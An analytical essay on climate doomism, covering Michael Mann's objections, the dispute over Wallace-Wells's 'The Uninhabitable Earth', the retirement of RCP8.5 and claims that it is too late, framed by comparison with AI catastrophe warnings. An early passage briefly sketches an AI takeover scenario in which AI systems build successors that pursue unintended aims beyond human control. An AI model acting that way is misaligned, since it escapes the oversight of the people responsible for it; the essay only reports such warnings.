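# The climate doomism debate and its lessons for warnings about AI catastrophe

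## What climate doomism means and what its critics object to

Climate doomism is the belief, or the message, that nobody can now prevent climate catastrophe. Its best-known critic is Michael Mann, a climate scientist at the University of Pennsylvania and a co-creator of the 1999 "hockey stick" graph, which compared recent warming with a thousand years of earlier temperatures. In Business Post's *‘Climate doom porn’ is dangerous and misleading, says expert*, he said that dangerous climate change had already arrived, but criticized media that push "climate doom porn". In a 2024 Harvard talk, reported in the Harvard Gazette's *Forget ‘doomers.’ Warming can be stopped, top climate scientist says*, he argued that the science does not justify doomism, which "potentially leads us down a path of inaction". He added that "bad actors" promote it because it keeps the people most likely to campaign from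 acting.

People who warn that artificial intelligence could end humanity now face similar labels, such as "fearmongers" in Salon's *Are we in the AI end times?* (2026) and "doomerism" in Abrams's *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence* (2026). Like climate campaigners, they predict a man-made catastrophe larger than anything in living memory and ask for costly restraint before it arrives.

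Existential risk from AI means the chance that AI systems cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. In one common scenario, AI systems become good enough at research to build their own successors, the successors pursue aims that nobody intended, and people lose the ability to stop them. Schliesser (2026), in *Existential Risks in an Age of Science*, adds that humans cannot follow the inner steps of such systems fast enough to catch the threat. Those who warn of this risk include street protesters, such as the group Stop AI, and people inside AI companies. A blog post by wennerberg (2026), *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, quotes Evan Hubinger, who leads work at the AI company Anthropic on making AI systems do what people intend. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Abrams quotes Elon Musk calling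 AI a "fundamental existential risk for human civilization". A person who gives extinction a 10% chance is not claiming that it is too late, which separates much AI warning from doomism in the sense above.

### Doomism and its neighbours

*I have no future* (2025), a comment in the journal *Environmental Sociology*, describes doomism in the strict sense, as the belief that it is too late to address climate change and that apocalyptic breakdown is inevitable. Critics also use the word more loosely, for overstated worst-case warnings and sometimes for plain pessimism. In *Action on climate change faces new threat*, an excerpt from their 2025 book, Mann and Hotez write of "soft doomism", the view that cutting emissions will not be enough by itself to prevent catastrophic warming. They apply the term to Kevin Anderson, a British climate scientist whom they call well respected, and to James Hansen,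 whose early predictions of warming came true. They say Hansen wants the world to consider geoengineering, such as putting reflective chemicals into the stratosphere. That may be a dangerous idea, but someone who proposes a remedy does not think the catastrophe is beyond prevention. Hansen disagrees with Mann about which remedies would suffice.

Four other terms get mixed up with doomism. Fatalism is the belief that nothing anyone does will change the outcome. Despair is the emotion of wanting an outcome while seeing no way to reach it, and a person can feel it without being a fatalist or giving up work for the cause. Apocalyptic framing presents a risk mainly as the end of civilisation or of humanity, whatever the speaker says about the chance of preventing it. Alarmism is the accusation that someone overstates a danger, and it usually comes from people who think the danger is small. For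 example, the Blaze Media article *'GOOD RIDDANCE': Trump dunks on climate alarmists over ridiculous doomsday scenario* (2026) treats human-caused climate change itself as an "imagined threat", which Mann would never do.

A scientist who expects 3°C of warming and campaigns for faster emissions cuts is not a doomist, because she thinks the amount of warming depends on what governments do. Her estimate is close to that of the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP), which projects up to 2.8°C by 2100 on current policies, according to the Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026). UNEP's other projections support her view that policy matters. It projects 2.6°C if countries carry out their pledges and keep up similar efforts afterwards, and about 2.1°C if they also meet their net-zero targets. Her opponents may still call her an alarmist. She may also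 despair at times, since believing that governments can limit warming doesn't rule that out.

A writer who says collapse is certain is a doomist in the strict sense. Roy Scranton, who wrote *Learning to Die in the Anthropocene*, holds that our civilisation is "already dead" and that people need "more hospice" rather than more politics. But *Too Late to Panic?*, an essay on Scranton and writers like him, notes that he still thinks humanity can survive and adapt if it accepts its limits. The essay also interprets such writers, partly against their own statements, as moved by a "radical hope" that something good, which nobody can yet picture, will come after the collapse. If that reading is right, a person can be certain of collapse without being in despair.

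Some journalists describe only worst cases. They use apocalyptic framing but may still believe that the world can prevent everything they describe. David Wallace-Wells, whose *The Uninhabitable Earth* (2019) is the usual example, writes in that book that the fight is "not yet lost". Critics who call such work doomism are using the loose sense of the word. They object to its selection and emphasis, and they would have to show that it leaves readers either with a false picture or believing it is too late.

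The last case is an activist who despaired and kept working. In Kill Your Darlings' *Coming Back from Climate Doomism*, she describes coming to believe that it was too late and that the species was "more or less doomed", at a time when environmental activism was her full-time job. She therefore held the doomist belief as well as feeling despair. One case can't show how common this is, but it does rule out any definition of doomism or despair that includes inaction. Some definitions come close to that. *Rejecting Climate Doomism*, a scholarly book chapter, moves almost directly from the belief to people who "look away and do nothing".

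### Three objections in one sentence

Mann's Harvard remarks contain three objections to doomism, and people who repeat them seldom distinguish them. The accuracy objection is that the science does not support doomism, so the message is false or overstated. The effect objection is that the message, true or not, causes demobilisation, a fall in action or support among people who would otherwise have acted. The interest objection is that bad actors promote doomism and that it benefits those who profit from inaction or attention. Mann identifies fossil-fuel interests as the main beneficiaries.

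Each of the three objections can apply without the other two. Some of the people Mann calls doomers believe that enough methane has already escaped, partly from thawing permafrost, to make extinction-level warming unavoidable. Mann answers that this doesn't fit the latest understanding of the "Great Dying", the mass extinction of 250 million years ago, or the evidence about today. If a student believes the methane claim, is frightened by it and joins a blockade of a gas terminal, and nobody profits from her error, only the accuracy objection applies.

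The objection that doomism discourages people from acting is clearest when the discouraging statement is true. UNEP concluded in 2026 that the world can no longer avoid passing 1.5°C by more than 0.1°C. If a volunteer reads this and resigns from her local group, a correct finding has demobilised her, and UNEP gains nothing from her resignation. The finding also undercuts Mann's claim at Harvard that it was not too late to keep warming below 1.5°C, so hopeful messages should be tested for accuracy too. His wider point still holds. On the best pathway UNEP assessed, warming peaks at about 1.7°C to 1.8°C around mid-century and has a roughly even chance of returning to 1.5°C or below by 2100, whereas every five years of carbon dioxide emissions at current levels adds around 0.1°C to the peak.

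Someone can also profit from a warning that is accurate and doesn't discourage action. "Doom porn sells", Mann and Hotez write, but an accurate article that sends its readers out to demonstrate may sell just as well. A publisher gains from attention whether or not readers act, while an oil company gains only if they stop acting. The charge that doomism helps polluters therefore depends on doomism discouraging action, or at least on polluters believing that it does. With AI, the suspected beneficiaries are the companies that build the technology, and the suspected profit is publicity. Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, treats AI extinction as a story that the AI industry has imposed.

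Interest is also the hardest of the three to establish, because it leads people to guess at motives. In *Discourses of climate delay*, Lamb, Mattioli and colleagues (2020) listed twelve arguments that accept climate change but justify doing little about it. They placed doomism among the arguments for "surrender", next to the claim that societies cannot change that much. They cautioned that people may offer such arguments in good faith and that the arguments often contain partial truths.

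### The effect objection as a chain

The effect objection is the one that matters most to people who already accept that the danger is real, and they tend to state it as if it were obvious. Hannah Ritchie, in Sustainability by Numbers' *Climate deniers and climate doomers are more alike*, drew a diagram in which deniers and doomers start from opposite messages and arrive at the same place, inaction. One of her readers asked where the data were. Others objected that many so-called doomers go on working to reduce harm. The disagreement is easier to follow once the objection is laid out as four premises:

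1. Catastrophic messages make people think it is too late.
2. That belief produces despair.
3. Despair reduces action.
4. The action lost in this way exceeds whatever action the alarm creates.

A catastrophic message does not necessarily lead people to conclude that it is too late to act. Greta Thunberg, the Swedish activist, told her audience at Davos in 2019 that she wanted them to panic, and then that she wanted them to act. Her speech was a fear appeal, a message that tries to change behaviour by describing a threat. She assumed that her listeners had efficacy, the belief that an action works and that one can carry it out, alone or with others. But listeners may still take such a message as a reason to give up. When the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that reviews climate science, issued what the press called a "final warning", some doomers took it as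 proof that nothing more could be done. Brierley, one of the panel's scientists, told the Big Issue that the report was "definitely not telling us that it can't be done". The episode shows that people can respond to a call to action with fatalism, but not that the report made anyone a fatalist, since the people who misread it were already doomers.

Whether believing that humanity is doomed leads to despair depends partly on what people mean when they say they believe it. In *Young people feel like they have no future due to climate change*, Ritchie doubts that everyone who agrees in a survey that humanity is "doomed" means it literally. Some may only mean that they are very worried about climate change, though she thinks many do mean it. If a survey cannot separate worry from fatalism, its results will misstate how strongly fatalism is linked to despair.

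Andreas Malm, who argues for sabotaging fossil-fuel infrastructure, gives mixed support to the claim that despair reduces action. He attacks Scranton and others for treating despair as fixed and so helping to bring about the outcome they predict. But in the same book, as *Too Late to Panic?* recounts, he imagines the despair that global heating has built up around the world finding an outlet in a more militant movement. He fears the conviction that resistance is pointless, which could stop even a person who feels no despair. In Ritchie's diagram, too, people have no reason to act if it is too late, however they feel about it. The belief that it is too late can therefore lead directly to inaction, and evidence that despairing people keep marching would not rule that out.

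The effect objection holds only if doomism discourages more campaigning than it prompts, so it could fail even if everything so far is true. A reply to Mann at Common Dreams grants that a few people will "curl into fetal surrender" but argues that far more will fight back. Suppose 1,000 people read a frightening article, 100 of whom would have campaigned anyway. If the article convinces 20 of those 100 that it is too late, and they stop, but moves 30 of the other 900 to start, there are ten more campaigners and the objection fails. But if each of the 20 was an organiser who would have brought in two others, the loss is 60 campaigners against a gain of 30, and the objection holds. When Mann says that doomism sidelines the people most likely to be on the front lines, he is in effect claiming that the people lost are like these organisers.

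Lamb and colleagues, whose typology did much to establish doomism as one of the arguments for delay, did not try to settle any of this. Citing earlier work, they wrote that doomist statements can leave people in a paralysing state of shock and resignation, and they called for research into how strongly such arguments influence behaviour and policy preferences. Message experiments, which randomly assign people to read different texts and then compare their beliefs and willingness to act, are the main test of whether catastrophic messages make people think it is too late and whether alarm prevents more action than it prompts. But they usually measure only what people say they intend to do after a few minutes' reading. The main evidence on the links between belief, despair and action comes from surveys and interviews with people who already despair, which makes it hard to tell what causes what.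 The activist in Kill Your Darlings spent her nights searching for ever worse predictions while her job kept the climate constantly on her mind. If activism deepens despair in this way, despairing people will look unusually active in a survey, even if despair is slowly wearing them out.

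## The dispute over worst-case climate journalism

In July 2017 New York magazine put "The Uninhabitable Earth", by the journalist David Wallace-Wells, on its cover. The article has nine parts, with headings such as "The end of food" and "Perpetual war", and describes in about 7,300 words what warming could do to people if governments made no serious effort to limit it. Axios picked out his claim that, without far more aggressive action, parts of the Earth would "likely become close to uninhabitable" as soon as the end of the century. The article became the most-read in the magazine's history. It is a good test of the accuracy objection because it is the usual example of doomism in the loose sense.

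Wallace-Wells wanted people to act. In an email that Eric Holthaus quoted in Grist, he argued that people who think the worst outcome is a few flooded cities won't press for the measures needed to prevent much worse. He said in Sierra Club's *Fear Factor*, a defence of the article, that people had some sense of what 2°C to 2.5°C of warming would mean but took it for the worst case. In his view it was only the median, with half of all possible outcomes worse.

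Wallace-Wells was less clear about which future he was describing. In the article he denied making predictions and offered a portrait of where the planet was heading "absent aggressive action". A few days later, in the preface to an annotated edition, Wallace-Wells (2017) said he had applied the best science to the "median and high-end" projections that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) gave for "business as usual". He also defended writing about worst cases, however unlikely. A reader who mistakes an unlikely worst case for a median projection will expect a much hotter world than the evidence supports.

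### What the scientists found wrong

Michael Mann, whom Wallace-Wells had interviewed but not quoted, replied on Facebook within a day. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Penn State climatologist criticizes terrifying NY Mag climate change story*, he objected to the "doomist framing" and said the article offered no extraordinary evidence for its extraordinary claim that the Earth would be uninhabitable by 2100. Wallace-Wells's title does suggest that, but he had made the claim only about parts of the Earth. Mann's two narrower complaints, about satellites and methane, were stronger.

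Seventeen scientists then commented on the article for Climate Feedback, a project in which researchers check press coverage of their field. Science Feedback's *Scientists explain what New York Magazine article on "The Uninhabitable Earth" gets wrong* (2017) reports that they rated the article's credibility −0.7 on a scale from −2 to +2.

The satellite complaint was about Wallace-Wells's claim that, according to new data, the world had warmed more than twice as fast since 1998 as scientists had believed. Carl Mears, who works on the satellite record, said the revised version did show a trend about 2.6 times as large as the old one. But 1998 was an unusually hot year, so trends that start then look small, and moving the start to 1999 cut the ratio to 1.6. Mann added that the revision only brought one record, which had shown less warming than the others, into line with them; it did not show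 that the world was warming twice as fast as scientists had believed.

Wallace-Wells wrote that Arctic permafrost holds twice as much carbon as the atmosphere, "all of it scheduled to be released", partly as methane, with 86 times the warming power of carbon dioxide. Charles Koven, who studies permafrost, replied that most of the old carbon would come out as carbon dioxide or dissolved in water. He also corrected the multiplier, because 86 compares equal weights of the two gases and the relevant comparison is per atom of carbon. A molecule of carbon dioxide weighs 2.75 times as much as one of methane, and each contains one carbon atom, so the corrected figure is 86 divided by 2.75, or about 31. Koven still called the thaw a potentially strong feedback and would not rule out something more serious than the models show.

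Several other errors presented local findings as global. Wallace-Wells wrote that temperature can shift by ten degrees or more in a decade, but Alexis Berg, a climate researcher at Harvard, knew of such swings only in Greenland, at the boundaries of ice ages. Wallace-Wells also predicted unprecedented droughts nearly everywhere people now grow food, but Richard Betts of the UK Met Office said that more drought in one region would generally go with less in another. Berg thought that even the sentence about parts of the Earth becoming close to uninhabitable rested on studies of one region, around the Persian Gulf, where for part of the year heat and humidity may exceed what the human body can survive.

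The reviewers also confirmed a good deal. Benjamin Horton found published support for a sea-level rise of at least four feet, and possibly ten, by the end of the century. David Battisti, whose own work on crops Wallace-Wells had cited, called the account of it mostly accurate. David Archer listed several false statements but thought the overall thrust was not wrong, and he didn't share the others' dislike of the tone. However, Victor Venema noted that the mistakes tended to exaggerate the risks. Carelessness alone would also have produced some errors that understated them, so it looks as if Wallace-Wells repeatedly chose the most frightening version of a finding.

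Berg and Daniel Swain were bothered most that Wallace-Wells moved from two degrees of warming to four to six without saying how likely each was. Fact-checking could not fix this omission. Swain thought Wallace-Wells had described some of the direst consequences accurately but had not conveyed their likelihood. Berg wanted him to discuss the odds, even if only in words rather than numbers.

Wallace-Wells made four corrections and called them minor. The magazine rewrote the sentence about satellite data to admit that the real story was "considerably less alarming than the headlines", and it changed ten degrees in a decade to five degrees in thirteen years. He was right that most of the article could stand with these corrections. But a writer can mislead readers with true sentences by describing only the bad end of the range of possible outcomes and leaving out the rest.

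### Whether to frighten readers at all

Mann also warned that overstatement feeds "a paralyzing narrative of doom and hopelessness", which was the main objection for other critics. In Grist, Holthaus argued that psychologists had repeatedly found that trying to scare people into action usually backfires, because frightened people stop thinking logically and most choose to flee. He worried in particular that people willing to read such an article would be lost from the pool of those working on solutions. In *The perils of maximal climate dystopia*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Crowder (2017) compared the article to the panic of someone lying awake at 3 a.m., unable to see a bright side to anything. But he conceded that such panic can help to motivate "daylight action", which is hard to reconcile with the idea that fear paralyses.

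The Sierra Club defence checked the sources Mann and Holthaus had cited. The paper behind Mann's claim also cited a study in which people who were more afraid of climate change paid closer attention to information about saving energy. Of Holthaus's three sources, one dealt mostly with whether fear can sway climate deniers, another was an opinion essay built on anecdotes, and the third did not mention fear. The defence also pointed to campaigns against smoking and drunk driving, where frightening messages have worked, mainly when they told people what to do. Neither side cited any test of how the disputed article affected its readers.

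Wallace-Wells answered that complacency is a far bigger problem than fatalism. David Roberts of Vox agreed, writing that the under-alarmed outnumber the over-alarmed "by many multiples". This answer rightly addresses the last premise of the effect objection, that alarm loses more action than it creates, but it is incomplete because it considers how many complacent people an article could usefully frighten and not who reads it. Most of the 2.5 million people who opened Wallace-Wells's article in its first days may already have worried about the climate. If so, Holthaus's fear for those readers matters more than the size of the complacent majority.

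Pierre Friedlingstein, another reviewer, raised a different concern, that the article was so easy to prove wrong that people could use it to imply the whole issue was exaggerated. James Hansen likewise told the Sierra Club author that exaggerated reporting of this kind "does more harm than good". The harm Friedlingstein described reaches even people who never read the article, but it comes from inaccuracy, so a careful writer can do a lot to avoid it. If fear itself paralyses people, accuracy doesn't prevent the harm, since an accurate account of a terrible danger is also frightening.

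### RCP8.5 and "business as usual"

To project how hot the world will get, researchers have to assume how much greenhouse gas people will emit. An emissions scenario sets out such an assumption decade by decade, together with the population, economic growth and energy use that would produce it. For more than ten years the highest scenario in wide use was RCP8.5, where RCP stands for "representative concentration pathway" and 8.5 is the extra heating in 2100, in watts per square metre. *Scenarios, schmenarios…* (2026), from the climate scientists' blog RealClimate, explains that the pathways' designers were trying to span 99% of the scenarios already published, and left finding a plausible economic story for each pathway until later. In RCP8.5's successor, SSP5-8.5, carbon dioxide emissions triple by 2075, according to *Impacts and risks of "realistic" global warming projections for the 21st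 century* (2024). *The IPCC and the challenge of ex post policy evaluation* (2022) points out that the world would have to go back to coal for that to happen.

Scientists and journalists often called this "business as usual", which can mean either a world in which governments adopt no climate policies or a forecast of what happens if people carry on as they are. Chris Field and Marcia McNutt, two senior American scientists, meant the first when they called the label "100% accurate" in 2021 (quoted in Pielke 2026, *RCP8.5 is Officially Dead*), but most newspaper readers would understand the second. In the same year the IPCC judged the likelihood of such high emissions to be low. It added that studies assuming no additional climate policy projected roughly constant carbon dioxide emissions until 2070, close to the intermediate scenarios. A modelling study, *Probabilistic Projections of Baseline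 21st Century CO2 Emissions* (2019), also found that two less extreme scenarios made better baselines, though a small fraction of its simulated futures exceeded the total emissions of SSP5-8.5.

RCP8.5 dominated research partly for practical reasons. To separate climate change from ordinary variation in the weather, modellers run the same model many times, which takes a lot of computing time. *The role of internal variability in global climate projections of extreme events* (2022) reports that many groups did this only for the highest scenario. Higher emissions also usually produce a larger signal. A journalist searching for published impacts would therefore have found many under RCP8.5, even though nobody had chosen it for being likely.

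In April 2026 the committee that designs scenarios for the next IPCC report dropped SSP5-8.5. *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)* (Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues, 2026) says that emissions that high "have become implausible" because of the cost of renewables, the emergence of climate policy and recent emission trends. *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios* (Hausfather, 2026) estimates that the new scenarios lead to 1.6°C to 3.3°C of warming in 2100, compared with 1.5°C to 4.7°C for the previous set. The medium scenario, which resembles today's policies, reaches 2.9°C. Some people think the new highest scenario is still too high. The climate scientist Jean-François Lamarque, quoted by the think tank AEI, found the upward bend in its emissions hard to justify. But *GCMagicc v1* (2026), which describes a fast climate model, says the old extremes could become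 plausible again if governments reversed their policies on a large scale, despite the economic forces that favour renewables.

Donald Trump said "good riddance" to the change and claimed that the United Nations' top climate committee had admitted its projections were wrong. McSweeney, Keating and Hausfather (2026), in *Factcheck*, noted that the IPCC doesn't develop or own the scenarios and hasn't published anything calling any of them wrong. RealClimate treated the change as routine, since modellers write new scenarios for every round and nobody in the 1980s could have foreseen fracking or cheap solar power. Friedlingstein had feared in 2017 that exaggeration would be used in roughly the way Trump used this change, although the change was a scheduled update by scientists.

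Pielke, a long-standing critic of RCP8.5, went further than the committee and wrote that the old scenarios "describe impossible futures". Van Vuuren and colleagues define a plausible scenario as one with a non-negligible likelihood, and they call plausibility a subjective judgment, so "implausible" in their sense is a weaker claim than "impossible". Pielke also rejects their explanation that the high end became implausible because of cheap renewables and climate policy. If the committee is right, Wallace-Wells used projections that the world later moved away from. If the high end was never plausible, he was wrong from the start, but so were many scientists, and he could hardly have learned this from the IPCC in 2017.

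His crop figures show how much the projected harm depends on the scenario. He wrote that, as a basic rule, staple cereal yields fall by 10% for each degree of warming, and concluded that a world five degrees hotter might have half as much grain. Under that rule, the loss is 47% at 4.7°C, the top of the old range, and 29% at 2.9°C, the warming in the new medium scenario.

The lower figure isn't a forecast either. Battisti explained in the Science Feedback review that the rule came from controlled field sites in countries such as India and Mexico, and described the effect of local temperature with everything else held equal. Berg objected that the rule applies only to crops already growing at their best temperature, that farmers can adapt, and that he had seen no study projecting a global loss of 50%. One of Battisti's points suggests larger losses, since the main grain regions will warm more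 than the global average. Changing the scenario lowers the headline loss by 18 percentage points but doesn't correct for applying field-trial results to world harvests.

### The argument for studying unlikely extremes

Some of the scientists who faulted the article still wanted people to think about worst cases. Venema wrote that such outcomes are not likely but make up "a large part of the total risk". Hypothetically, if there is a 95% chance of damage worth 10 units and a 5% chance of damage worth 400, the likely outcome contributes 9.5 units to the average damage and the unlikely one contributes 20, about two thirds of the total. Planning only for the likely outcome would therefore ignore most of the risk. But readers who learn about the 400 and not the 5% will expect more than thirteen times the average damage, which is why Berg wanted the odds in the article.

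In "Climate Endgame", published in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences in 2022, Luke Kemp and colleagues argued that researchers had dangerously neglected how climate change could lead to societal collapse or human extinction. They called for studies of whether warming could cause mass extinctions, how it could kill very large numbers of people, and how it could set off chains of conflict, political instability and financial failure. They also wanted a single assessment that combined the results with other global dangers. Kristie Ebi, a co-author, had criticized Wallace-Wells in 2017 for leaving out how people adapt to heat and how health agencies respond to outbreaks. Her two positions are consistent, because a worst case is useful for planning only if someone has worked it out carefully.

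Matthew Burgess, Roger Pielke and Justin Ritchie replied in the same journal that nobody should understate or overstate catastrophic risks, and that the literature already gave extreme emissions scenarios too much attention. (Justin Ritchie and Hannah Ritchie, who compared doomers with deniers, are different people.) Kemp and his co-authors answered that the risks were neglected, plausible and safe to study.

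Both sides can be right about the literature, because they were counting different kinds of studies. A study of crop yields under RCP8.5 uses an extreme scenario but doesn't examine what a government does when harvests fail in several countries at once. There could be thousands of such studies and very few on collapse. Burgess and his co-authors have the better case about emissions, especially since 2026, but Kemp and his co-authors have the better case about consequences, because less extreme emissions could still lead to extreme warming.

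The world could reach 4°C by burning far more fossil fuel than anyone now expects, as in RCP8.5. It could also get there on ordinary emissions if the climate is more sensitive to them than the central estimate suggests. Hausfather estimates a one-in-four chance of passing 4°C by 2150 under the new medium scenario. IAMC's *Scenarios for CMIP7*, a summary from the modellers' consortium, adds that warming could still exceed 4°C by 2100 under the new high scenario, given uncertainty about the climate system. Swain similarly argued in 2017 that a future worse than expected is more likely than one better than expected.

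These odds are harder to supply than Berg's request implied. Van Vuuren and colleagues decline to give probabilities for their scenarios because any method of estimating them needs judgments that researchers don't widely share. They say only that the high scenario should be "as high as plausible" and is probably less likely than those in the middle. Their scenarios also leave out the damage that climate change would do to economies and populations, an omission they expect to matter most at the high end. A reporter can still say that an outcome lies at the edge of what scientists consider plausible.

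### The turn towards optimism

Wallace-Wells revised his own account as the projections fell. In "Beyond Catastrophe", published in the New York Times Magazine in October 2022, he wrote that warming this century would most likely fall between two and three degrees, and that expected warming had been cut almost in half in five years. He gave much of the credit to cheap renewable energy and political mobilisation. Other writers grew more hopeful around the same time, and in 2023 Kyle Paoletta criticized the new calm in a Harper's essay, "The Incredible Disappearing Doomsday". The change was partly one of emphasis, because three degrees sounded like a disaster compared with the 1.5°C people had hoped for, but like progress compared with the five degrees they had been expecting.

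The Guardian's 2024 survey of IPCC authors seemed to support the opposite view, but most of the answers were consistent with "Beyond Catastrophe". Of the 380 who replied, 77% expected at least 2.5°C of warming this century and almost half expected at least 3°C, while only 6% thought the world would stay within 1.5°C. The newspaper rightly presented this as grim news. The replies show the mood of well-informed people, but they are weak evidence about emissions, because future warming depends heavily on what governments do, and an expert on glaciers or malaria has no special knowledge of that.

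By 2026 Wallace-Wells had changed his mind about adaptation as well as temperature. In the interview *A Familiar Disaster* (Buller and Wallace-Wells, 2026), he said he had underrated how far adaptation could make a hotter future livable. He also cited an estimate that the extra fossil fuel burned in going from 1.5°C to 2°C of warming would cause 153 million premature deaths from air pollution, and said this was almost certainly more than the direct effects of climate change would kill this century.

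He was still worried, though. He complained that political leaders now accept a future they recently called intolerable, and said that the world was "on track to meet" the future in the most alarming IPCC reports. That is true if he meant the reports that warned against exceeding 1.5°C or 2°C of warming, but false if he meant the 4°C to 5°C associated with RCP8.5. He made a similar mistake in his 2017 article, where he blurred the distinction between the median and the high end.

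He also doubted his old method of raising the alarm. He thought it had worked for a time in the late 2010s, but after the Los Angeles fires of January 2025 produced no large protests, he wondered whether it had "burned out". He said activism had faded even though surveys showed about as much concern about the climate as ever. He also had other explanations, including the pandemic and a loss of solidarity between countries, so his doubt is a reason to look for evidence on the effect objection but does not settle it.

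The specific objections to the article's accuracy were sound. The claims about satellite data and sudden temperature shifts were wrong or misleading as printed, and the magazine changed both. The reviewers also had good evidence against the claims about methane and the end of food. The complaint that the article left out likelihoods has grown stronger since 2017, because the emissions behind the worst projections now look implausible to the people who design the scenarios.

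The objection is not a good argument against all reporting of worst cases. Several of the scientists who made it also wanted worst cases to get more attention, and warming could still exceed 4°C without RCP8.5. Wallace-Wells was also not a doomist in the strict sense of believing it was too late to prevent catastrophe, as Jonathan Franzen and Jem Bendell later argued. He wanted to persuade people to act, so he described a world that had failed to. Guy McPherson, whom Wallace-Wells had also interviewed, made the most extreme version of the strict claim, telling his followers that humans could be extinct by the middle of 2026. According to Grist, McPherson thought Wallace-Wells's article "largely captures my message".

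## The claim that it is too late, and the charge that it serves delay

People who say it is too late to stop climate change can mean that governments have missed a temperature target, that modern societies will collapse, or that humans will die out. Each claim needs its own evidence, and refuting one may not refute the others.

### Too late for what?

Guy McPherson, a retired ecologist from the University of Arizona, holds that it is too late for humans to survive, and gave 2026 as the date of extinction. According to McIntosh, a Scottish writer on climate change, he based that date on the warming he expected and the loss of species that people depend on. Nicholas, Hall and Schmidt (2020) recall in *The faulty science, doomism, and flawed conclusions of Deep Adaptation* that he had already predicted the end of civilisation by 2018, and that in 2012 he predicted warming would kill much of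 humanity by 2020. Neither prediction came true, and more than eight billion people were alive in October 2026.

Jem Bendell, a professor of sustainability leadership at the University of Cumbria, thinks it is too late to save modern societies. He put his paper *Deep Adaptation* (2018) online himself after refusing to make the changes a journal's reviewers asked for, and people downloaded it more than half a million times in a year. *Deep Adaptation* predicts "inevitable near-term social collapse due to climate change" and describes extinction as possible. McIntosh reports that Bendell wrote on his blog that many and perhaps most countries had about ten years before collapse.

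In "What If We Stopped Pretending", published by the New Yorker in September 2019, the novelist Jonathan Franzen treated 2°C of warming as roughly the point of no return, after which the climate would go on changing by itself. He thought the world would cross it, mainly because he couldn't imagine governments and voters accepting the sacrifices needed to avoid it. He still wanted people to cut emissions, since that would delay the worst effects.

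Roger Hallam, a co-founder of the British protest movement Extinction Rebellion, told the BBC in 2019 that science predicted the deaths of six billion people this century. McIntosh checked the paper that Hallam's manifesto cited for a similar figure and found no such claim in it. Ken Caldeira, a climate scientist at the Carnegie Institution, knew of no good peer-reviewed study that gave deaths on that scale a substantial probability. Hallam used apocalyptic framing and a number he could not support to get people onto the streets, but he was not a doomist in the strict sense, because he was asking how to avoid extinction and urging people to act.

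David Suzuki, a Canadian scientist and broadcaster, caused the most surprise because he had campaigned for so long. *'It's too late'* (Legree, 2025) quotes him telling the news site iPolitics in July 2025 that the world should have acted on the warnings of a 1988 conference and that "it's too late" now. He soon narrowed this claim in a column with Hanington, which said that it was too late to prevent further heating and perhaps too late for gradual change, but that solutions existed. *No, David Suzuki hasn't given up on the climate fight* (Stringer-Holden, 2025) reported that he now advised people to work in their communities instead of trying to force change through legal, political and economic systems.

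According to Ricochet's *David Suzuki refuses to give young people hopium about the future*, he also thinks it is in many ways too late to save most living species. That goes far beyond the evidence. In 2022 the IPCC estimated that 3% to 14% of the land species it had assessed would face a very high risk of extinction at 1.5°C of warming, and up to 29% at 3°C. Suzuki's argument relies on planetary boundaries, which are limits researchers have proposed for nine natural systems. He says humanity has crossed seven of them. He called these boundaries tipping points in a later interview quoted by the Western Standard, but researchers place a boundary where the risk starts to rise, and crossing it does not mean the damage has become unstoppable.

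### What happens to warming when emissions stop

McPherson, Bendell and Franzen all assume that warming has or soon will have enough momentum to continue whatever people do. The main scientific reply is that warming roughly stops once carbon dioxide emissions reach net zero, meaning people remove as much of the gas from the air as they add.

Scientists used to talk about decades of further warming "in the pipeline". The deep ocean warms slowly, so if the amount of carbon dioxide in the air stayed constant, the surface would go on warming until the ocean caught up. But the amount would stay constant only if people kept emitting, because oceans and plants absorb about half of human emissions. If emissions stop, the absorption continues and the amount in the air falls. The resulting cooling roughly cancels the delayed warming. Andrew MacDougall and colleagues tested this in 18 climate models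 in 2020. Fifty years after emissions stopped, the average change in temperature was −0.07°C, and individual models ranged from −0.36°C to +0.29°C.

The peak temperature depends mostly on how much carbon dioxide people emit in total. The IPCC's best estimate is 0.45°C of warming for every trillion tonnes. People emit about 40 billion tonnes a year, which adds about 0.018°C. A tonne emitted after the world passes 1.5°C or 2°C adds about as much warming as a tonne emitted before, so there is no year after which cutting emissions stops making a difference.

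In *The biggest mistakes in climate communications, part 2*, Bendell objects that immediate net zero is impossible and that the models behind the reply leave out methane and other parts of the system. He also points out that pollution from burning fossil fuels masks some of the warming, so ending their use would cause a jump in temperature. He is right that nobody can stop emissions overnight, but scientists use the imaginary case of immediate net zero to find out whether past emissions have already made large further warming unavoidable, and it doesn't need to be achievable for that purpose. The masking effect is also real, but methane lasts only about 12 years in the air, and the IPCC found that strong cuts to it would limit the warming from cleaner air.

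The reply has limits that its supporters sometimes omit. Temperatures stop rising at net zero but do not fall by themselves, and Nicholas and colleagues accept that seas would rise by around a metre over the next few hundred years even if the world met the 1.5°C target. The reply also covers only physics. Mann and Hotez accuse James Hansen of mixing gloomy assumptions about policy with assumptions about how the climate works, and the same distinction separates Franzen and Suzuki from McPherson. A climate model can show that McPherson is wrong about what is physically unavoidable, but it can't show that governments will reach net zero, which Franzen doubted. His doubt may be reasonable, but it is a forecast about choices that his readers will help make.

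### How 1.5°C became a cliff edge

In the Paris Agreement of 2015, governments promised to hold warming well below 2°C and to try to limit it to 1.5°C. Three years later the IPCC compared the two levels and found that staying near 1.5°C would require cutting carbon dioxide emissions by about 45% from their 2010 level by 2030. The Guardian reported in its headline that the world had 12 years to limit "climate change catastrophe", which turned a date for cutting emissions to meet one target into a deadline for preventing catastrophe.

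*Notes from the other existential risk*, an essay by a climate campaigner, describes what followed. The target helped campaigners, who could hold governments to it, but many people came to imagine it as the edge of a cliff. When 2024 became the first full year above 1.5°C, the movement had to explain that it hadn't lost, and hurriedly switched to saying that every fraction of a degree matters. One year above 1.5°C doesn't breach the target, which refers to the average over about two decades. But that explanation could only help briefly, because the average was also rising towards 1.5°C.

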